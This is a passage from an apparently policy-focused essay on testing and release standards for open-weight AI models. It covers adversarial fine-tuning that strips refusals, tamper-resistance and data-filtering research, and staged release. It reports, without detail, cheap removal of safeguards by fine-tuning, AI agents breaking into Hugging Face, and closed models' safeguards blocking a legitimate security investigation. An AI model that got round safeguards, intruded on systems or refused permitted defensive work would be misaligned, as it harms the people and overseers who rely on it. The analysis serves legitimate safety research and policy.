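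Lehane replies that the leading laboratories already largely set their own rules, and that public standards with independent verification would replace this private system. He wants industry-written standards to supplement binding law. He would apply the strictest requirements only to the few companies with the most capable systems, which would spare start-ups and most developers of open models. OpenAI has also endorsed a California bill that would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence.

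OpenAI's support for a common limit is not obviously selfish. If every company had to stop at the same score, the leader would have to stop first, and its rivals could catch up. But a leading company that helped write the monitoring test would know better than anyone how to pass it.

Lehane's reply makes a convincing case for public standards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept one that could stop it. Pachocki's call for mandatory requirements comes much closer to that than the September proposal, which avoids automatic licensing or approval. To use the companies' expertise without giving them the final decision, a committee could let them propose and criticise tests but have people with no financial interest in the models set the passing scores.

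## Testing models that others can modify

Developers usually test the version of a model they plan to release. For an open-weight model, this can badly understate the risk because others can modify it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it gave the model long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

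People who download a model can make similar changes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that removing a model's safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

A worst-case evaluation tests what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing a "reasonable range" of the changes that a malicious party could "feasibly" make. Inspectors could disagree about what "reasonable" and "feasibly" mean, so a standard has to replace these words with specifics.

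### What a test standard has to fix

A test result means little unless the testers describe the attacker they assumed. Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 developers' safety policies for *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Magic, which develops AI for programming, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models have largely published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release.

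Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These choices affect the numbers directly. Suppose a modified model has a 1% chance of completing a task on any one try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% over five tries and 63% over 100. A tester who allows only five tries is assuming an attacker with little time or money, even if the test report never mentions an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75% on professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably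 could not.

The standard also has to list the modifications that testers must try. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. Even two fine-tuning tests can be hard to compare, because one laboratory may report the number of steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) while another reports the amount of text or computing used. A standard should require laboratories to report all three.

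The tools a model can use also affect test results. In OpenAI's study, most of the improvement in biology came from ending the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. A laboratory that tested the model without a browser would have missed much of what an attacker could get from it.

Readers need a baseline to interpret a score. Developers often compare a new model with existing ones to estimate its marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible. For a fair comparison, testers have to modify the older models too and give them the same tools. They also have to date the comparison, because the gap between models can change quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how new closed models pulled ahead in 2025, but an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 came close to them again soon afterwards. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series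 of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much risk. A standard should therefore also require comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the scores of human experts.

Finally, the standard has to specify how testers report uncertainty. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 52 questions, so chance alone could give a model that would get half of all such questions right a score anywhere from about 36% to 64%. A confidence interval shows this error, but it doesn't account for an attacker who gets better results from the model than the testers did. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A test report should therefore list the methods the testers did not try.

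### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a technically expert attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could do substantial further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They reduced the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing its general abilities, then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these copies.

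The researchers compared the biology copy with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

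Further training did much less for cybersecurity. The researchers trained the copy on 264 hacking puzzles, but its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and the copy still scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Other ways of drawing out its abilities raised its scores by no more than four percentage points.

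OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology. The study is unusually specific, but it leaves gaps under each heading a standard would need.

| Item | What OpenAI's study specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
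| Adversary | Expert skills, at least $1 million of computing | Attackers with greater resources |
| Modifications | Training to end refusals and to improve biology and hacking skills | Restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training |
| Tools | A web browser and a command-line terminal | More elaborate systems that divide a task among several AI agents |
| Baselines | o3, other open models, and human experts in biology | The other open models after the same training; human scores in cybersecurity |
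| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | How much a better attack would have added |

The gap in the baselines probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was relative to rival open models, because the researchers had trained it for the tests and left the rivals unmodified. The gaps in modifications and tools may have made it look safer than it was, since a more thorough attacker might have drawn out more of its capabilities.

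METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release (METR, 2025). It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore read the modified model's scores but do not know what score would have stopped the release.

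The conclusion also applies to only one model, compared with other models available in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How few developers run such tests

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights. In the study, published by the research organisation RAND, they propose "proportional evaluation". They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

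Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that such tests are uncommon and that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Some developers may run tests without publishing them, but buyers and regulators cannot rely on results that nobody outside the company has seen.

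Cost is an obstacle. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) argues that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A volunteer group cannot spend $1 million attacking its own model, and for a weak model the money would be wasted. A standard could scale the assumed attacker's budget to the model's capabilities. Most general-purpose models would be tested with a cheap, fixed attack supplied with the standard, and only those near the frontier would need a study like OpenAI's.

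### How long safeguards last

A worst-case evaluation assumes that the attacker gets past the safeguards. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive modification, or at least take a lot of work to remove. To test such a safeguard, they fine-tune the protected model on material related to the unwanted skill and measure how much training it takes for the skill to appear.

Safeguards that developers add after the main training have resisted modification poorly. They include refusal training, "unlearning", which tries to erase a skill from a finished model, and methods designed to resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report that they withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack them, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend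 to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This gap between developers' results and those of other teams is a strong reason for a standard to require that an outside team attack the safeguards.

Filtering removes hazardous text before the model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the full collection. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. A more selective version, which sent some flagged documents to a small AI classifier for a second check, used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

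The filtered models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. They also kept their protection after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. A company could therefore destroy that safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

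These results have several limits. The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, not the ability to carry out an attack. Even knowledge was difficult to measure, because always picking the longest of the four answers in the original test would have scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also had to remove questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models still did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped with this weakness, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

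How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how thoroughly a developer does it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field. It has been less effective at preventing toxic language or removing niche scientific topics, and nobody yet knows how well it can separate attacking computer systems from defending them. Broad filtering also has a drawback, since a model that knows little virology is less useful to a vaccine researcher.

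A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), extended the approach to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and larger models needed more computing to recover the lost ability. The finding about larger models is encouraging because the most capable models are usually large, although the largest model in the study was small by the standards of today's language models.

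*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge while the model is still learning everything else. To make a one-billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for something dangerous, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about frontier models. Earlier defences fared poorly when other teams attacked them, so an independent attack would be a more convincing test.

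Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the original finding. They attacked the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, depending on the test setup. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because their runs stopped after 293 steps, while the original tests continued to 10,000. But they also show that an unfiltered model, which still has all its knowledge, can appear more resistant than a filtered one. A developer could exploit this to pass a badly designed test.

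### What the draft standards cover

Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, is still a draft. It covers the quality of generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. A hospital could use prompt-based tests to check a chatbot before buying it. However, such tests do not change the model's weights, so the draft's scope does not settle which adversary to assume or which modifications to try. Testers could still give a model the same prompts before and after modification, which would at least make the results comparable.

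NIST's guidance comes closer to what a worst-case evaluation needs, but it is spread over separate documents. The draft on managing misuse risk, AI 800-1, recommends that developers begin with profiles of who might misuse a model and how, but it doesn't set a fixed level of skill or budget for the adversary. The January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, including statistical uncertainty. It is useful for recording which tools the model had, how many tries it got and which models it was compared with. Neither document sets a minimum list of modifications to test.

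A committee could build on this material by turning NIST's profiles into two or three standard adversaries, each with a budget and a deadline, and using the benchmark guidance for the reporting rules. It would have to write the list of modifications itself and keep it in an annex with an expiry date.

### Whether "tamper-resistant" can be a requirement

A clause saying that a model "shall be tamper-resistant" would not be usable today. The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose that each attack A needs a number of steps T(A) to bring a model up to a fixed score on a test of the unwanted skill. Rosati and colleagues define resistance to a whole set of attacks by the fastest one:

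resistance = the smallest T(A) among all the attacks in the set

If testers add another attack to the set, the result can only fall or stay the same. If three attacks take 8,000, 5,000 and 6,000 steps, the resistance is 5,000. If someone then finds a fourth that takes 300, the resistance falls to 300, although the model has not changed. A laboratory can therefore show that a safeguard failed within a certain number of steps, but not that it will always last that long.

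An attack that needs many training steps may still be inexpensive. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. Finding suitable training text might be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how much harder.

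Testing tools are improving. *TamperBench* (2026) systematically stress-tests model safety under fine-tuning and other tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed two earlier toolkits and found that no framework covered the full range of attacks. They also warned that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well only on tests the developers choose.

A standard can still require a narrower claim that others can check. The developer would name the unwanted skill, the attacks used from the current annex, and how much text, computing and money each attack took before the safeguard failed. If the safeguard held, the developer would report the point at which testing stopped. An outside assessor would repeat at least one attack and try another the developer had not seen. The resulting claim might be "no recovery after 300 million tokens under the 2027 attack set". This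 is much less reassuring than "tamper-resistant", but a later team can repeat the test or disprove the claim.

Worst-case evaluation is closer to ready for use as a requirement because it does not depend on a safeguard lasting. The developer removes what protection it can and measures what the model can then do. If the modified model remains well below a dangerous level, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss, the durability of its refusals matters much less. Tse and colleagues would also set warning levels more conservatively for open weights, which would leave some room for attacks the testers missed. If the modified model comes close to the dangerous level, the developer should not count a safeguard as lasting protection merely because it survived the attacks in the current annex.

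## Setting conditions for releasing model weights

After a worst-case evaluation, a developer has to decide whether to publish the weights, and companies disagree sharply about when that is wise. In July 2026 a group of them signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which likens open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. According to The Decoder, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open weights riskier because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them.

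Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon sell the chips or computing that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei concedes a ban would protect companies like his from competition but says this has never been his goal.

### What openness makes possible

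Some safety research requires a model's weights. Tse and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which researchers can only partly do through a hosted service. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims or attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use. Rosati and colleagues could dispute the data-filtering results described earlier because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. But repeating a model's training also requires the data and code.

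Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. A clinic without reliable internet can use a model offline, and a university can fine-tune one for a language that commercial developers neglect.

The clearest case of open models being used for defense came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators tried advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The investigators used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead. This is only one incident, and a closed provider could have met the same need by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals. But Hugging Face would have had to arrange that access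 before the break-in or during it.

Open models can also push prices down. Once weights are public, any hosting firm can offer the model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among hosts drives prices towards the cost of computing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in August 2026 GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored 60 on an index of AI performance at $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. These figures show that a cheaper rival existed, but not that competition among hosts lowered its price, because GLM-5.3's developer had not yet published the weights.

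Nobody has a good measure of the total economic benefit of open advanced AI. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that estimate concerns ordinary software. The paper found few studies of open advanced AI.

### What a developer gives up

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. If those people had downloaded a model instead, its developer would have had no logs of their use and could not have banned them.

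All products built on a popular open model may inherit its security flaws, and their makers may never install a fix. Hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or images are also unreliable, because users can remove them or run the model without them.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the original developer's. Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but once one professional team has done it and posted the result, ordinary users can download it.

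The size of the largest models still limits who can use them at home. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. But people can rent suitable computers or use compressed versions. Hugging Face's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one person can download a file many times or pass it on to others.

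Whether a model helps attackers more than defenders depends on the type of risk. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the maintainers who fix the flaws. Amodei argues that biology is different, because a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. This is a good reason to judge biological and cyber risks separately. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of AI, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase it.

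### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026, it estimated the gap at about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

These figures suggest how long restricting a closed model might work. If a closed provider finds a dangerous skill in January and limits access to it, someone may publish weights with a similar skill between May and August. A committee could use that period as a warning. When a closed model first reaches a dangerous level, developers of open models would know to prepare for full testing, and defenders would know roughly how long they had.

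An average gap can hide large differences between skills, however. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only a few points behind the leading models on a broad index. US and British government testers also examined it on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software. It did not run code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of the tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

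### Marginal and cumulative risk

A reviewer has to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, from test scores. Suppose an invented test consists of dangerous tasks. After worst-case modification, a new model completes 55% of them. The best model that anyone can already download completes 50% after the same modification:

added capability = 55 − 50 = 5 percentage points

A reviewer might reasonably decide that five points is too little to justify withholding a useful model. Then another developer publishes a model that scores 60%, and others follow at 65%, 70% and 75%. Each adds five points to the last, so each passes the same review:

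(55 − 50) + (60 − 55) + (65 − 60) + (70 − 65) + (75 − 70) = 25

The score of the best downloadable model has risen from 50% to 75%, but reviewers compared each release with the one before it and never saw a rise of more than five points. Comparing each release with the fixed baseline recommended earlier can reveal the total rise. If the standard also required a full review whenever a model scored more than 10 points above the original 50%, the third release, at 65%, would trigger one.

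Small differences are also hard to measure. If each model attempted a separate random sample of 100 such tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so a measured gap of five points could easily be due to chance. Each sample would need about 765 tasks to reduce the margin to five points. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number needed, but a test with a few dozen questions is unlikely to show whether a gap that small is real.

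The result depends on which existing models the reviewer counts. Suppose the best closed model scores 70% without its safeguards and the new open model scores no higher. By that comparison, the open model adds nothing. But an attacker using the closed model has to get past its filters, may lose the account, and might complete only 20% of the tasks, so it is fairer to compare the open model with what an attacker can actually obtain.

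GLM-5.3 is another example of how much the choice of test matters. The scores below are percentages from the model card published by its developer, the Chinese company Z.AI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

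GLM-5.3 scores 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3 at finding flaws but 22.2 points higher at exploiting them. A reviewer who looked only at CyberGym, the flaw-finding test, might have considered the release a minor step. Z.AI ran the cyber tests on its own model, and it tested the model as built, not after a worst-case modification. The scores also don't translate directly into harm, because ExploitBench gives partial credit for the earlier steps of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on it in Z.AI's table, though the government testers never saw the model achieve the worst outcome.

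Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company with enough skill and computing power could have attempted something similar. A fair baseline therefore has to include what an expert team could build from the older models.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their risk management framework for open weights in November 2026. It applies only to open models close to the frontier. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They propose judging a release on four dimensions:

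- Deployment environment: where people will use the model, and under what oversight. For open weights this could be almost anywhere.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, from criminals to careless users and the model's own faults.
- Enabling capability: what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, whatever the released version refuses to do.
- Societal resilience: how well society could withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA screen their orders.

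A model is too dangerous to publish when its capabilities, the threats and the environment together create more risk than society can handle. The same model could therefore become acceptable to publish in three years if defences improve. Open releases can help improve them by giving defenders better tools.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the developer can only limit the damage by other means, such as asking hosting sites to remove copies.

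Open models should enter the stricter zones at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because the provider of a closed model can monitor customers and cut them off, while some people who download an open model will remove its safeguards. For example, a closed model might enter the yellow zone when it completes 60% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, and an open model when it completes 45%. Both figures are invented, since Tse and colleagues give no numbers and recommend "holistic judgment".

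This reasoning is sound, but two inspectors could still put the same model in different zones. Societal resilience is particularly hard to apply because Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the receiving society, while published weights reach every society at once. A country with good cyber defences may absorb a release that seriously harms a country without them. A committee would have to decide whose resilience counts, and the cautious choice is to use the resilience of the least protected places where the harm could plausibly occur.

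Tse and colleagues also scale the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them can have a simplified evaluation. This spares small developers unnecessary work, but as closed models improve, equally dangerous releases will fall further behind them and receive less scrutiny. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have shifted the threshold for release. A fixed baseline would make that review much easier to check.

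### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

The framework's main practical example is GLM-5.3, one of Z.AI's own products. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model to find security flaws, but the model became skilled at exploiting them faster than the company expected.

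Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before the company widened access. Z.AI also published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Z.AI released the full weights after completing its evaluations. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner is not a neutral source, because Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.AI.

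The delay gave defenders more of a head start than most open releases do, but two weeks is short. A maintainer has to confirm a flaw, repair it and persuade users to install the update, and some organisations take months to install it. Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the weights once they were public. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights only weeks earlier, but the two positions are compatible because a company can oppose a ban and still object to particular releases.

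Outsiders cannot tell what Z.AI learned during the two weeks. Its model card has detailed scores for programming and hacking but no results from safety tests. Tse and colleagues also do not say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in. Without further conditions, a developer could wait two weeks, change nothing and call the release staged. A standard that allows staged release should therefore require the developer to state in advance which findings would extend the delay or cancel the release, and to publish the results afterwards.

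### Other proposals for staged and tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered system in which developers must do more to demonstrate safety before opening more dangerous models. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only researchers with verified credentials download it, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

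Downloads for vetted researchers carry a risk that sandboxes largely avoid. Suppose a developer sends the weights to 200 researchers and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, whether by carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

A single leak of the weights makes a restricted release public, so a sandbox is the better choice for a model too dangerous to publish, even though it costs more to run and limits what researchers can do. The think tank also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to open at any tier.

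Licence terms are a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

Barrett and colleagues, in their risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, list staged release and structured access (letting people use a model under controls) among the measures a developer can take. They also recommend that developers document the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. Developers would publish much of this but could leave out details that might help attackers. A similar documentation requirement would be useful in a standard because developers would have to explain why they chose a full download over a sandbox.

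The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice requires safeguards that suit how a company distributes its model and are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. It does not ban publishing weights, but one safeguard it gives as an example is staged access, which can include not making the weights downloadable at first.

The chapter also requires companies to protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But it is a marginal-risk rule with no fixed baseline, so each powerful open release reduces the security duties of every company with a weaker model. A standard that copied the exemption should compare models separately for each danger, because a model can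 be weaker overall and still be better at biology.

### The case against restricting weights

Opponents argue that restrictions on open models could make people less safe. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects people who lose access to these models to look elsewhere. They may secretly use unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or move to providers outside Western regulation. In each case, regulators would see less of what people were doing.

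This matters most in countries that cannot train large models themselves. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. For many other countries, downloading an already trained model is one of the few ways to adapt AI to their own languages and laws without sending data abroad.

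Gomes also disputes that fine-tuning is a special weakness of open models. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. A ban on downloads would not have prevented this. However, OpenAI could have checked the examples, suspended the account or withdrawn the service. A developer can do none of these things once someone has downloaded the model.

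His evidence that restrictions displace risk is indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people evade rules about AI, but neither involves restrictions on open weights. His comparison with encryption is closer. In the 1990s, the US government failed to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, because people could copy it as easily as they can copy weights today.

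That comparison is convincing for weights that are already public, but much less so for weights that only one company has. A developer that keeps its weights secure can prevent their spread, at least until a competitor publishes something similar. Given the gap of four to seven months, it may gain only a little time. Gomes himself accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

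He would prefer to put safeguards in the chips that run the models, so that others could verify what the hardware was doing. Most chips in use today do not allow this, and he acknowledges that governments could abuse such controls to suppress legitimate research. One of his proposed rules would also tie the most capable models to approved installations and prevent unauthorised copying, which is hard to distinguish from restricting open weights for those models.

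In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on whether to restrict widely available model weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the open models the NTIA considered were far weaker than those of 2026.

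Two years later, the White House planned a voluntary testing scheme that would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Citing US press accounts, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government for testing. The government could still review an open model later if its abilities jumped, though by then many people might have downloaded it.

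Open-source advocates also worry about who would benefit from restrictions. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* sees a greater danger in the government favouring one kind of model over another, which could hold back innovation and give officials influence over access to information. The letter that Microsoft organised adds that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of closed models.

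### What a release clause could require

There is strong evidence that unconditional release leads to a loss of control over the weights, but weaker evidence that it has caused harm so far. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but one such attack is weak evidence of how much harm open weights add overall.

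There is strong evidence that openness benefits research, private use and, in at least one case, defence. This supports keeping most models freely available, but it does not show that a developer has to publish a frontier model's weights on the first day, or without tests, to obtain those benefits.

The two camps are closer on testing than their letters and essays suggest. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable open models regularly, but only after the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate on security.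 Not every advocate of openness would accept such tests, and the two proposals differ on whether the law should require them.

For general-purpose models near the frontier, a release clause could require the developer to:

1. report the worst-case result for each danger separately, next to results for the best downloadable model under the same attacks and for a fixed baseline
2. state how far the best downloadable score has risen since the baseline date, counting every developer's releases
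3. list the release options it considered, from hosted access to a full download, and give reasons for its choice
4. stage the release if any result reaches a warning level, and name in advance the length of each stage and the findings that would stop it
5. give affected defenders early access, for example the maintainers of software in which the model has found flaws
6. publish the safety results no later than the weights, leaving out details that would help an attacker
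7. protect the weights from theft until their release

Most of these conditions would add little work for a developer that already runs a worst-case evaluation. Volunteers with a modest model would need only to run the cheap standard attack and briefly record the result. A law or a public authority should set the warning level, as with a stopping rule.

The second requirement needs a shared record, because no developer can reliably keep track of everyone else's releases. A public testing institute could keep one, listing the highest score any downloadable model has reached for each danger, the date and the exact test version. Whenever a test changed, the institute would have to retest the old baseline models on the new version, which it could do because their weights would still be available.

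## Dividing duties and checking that they are met

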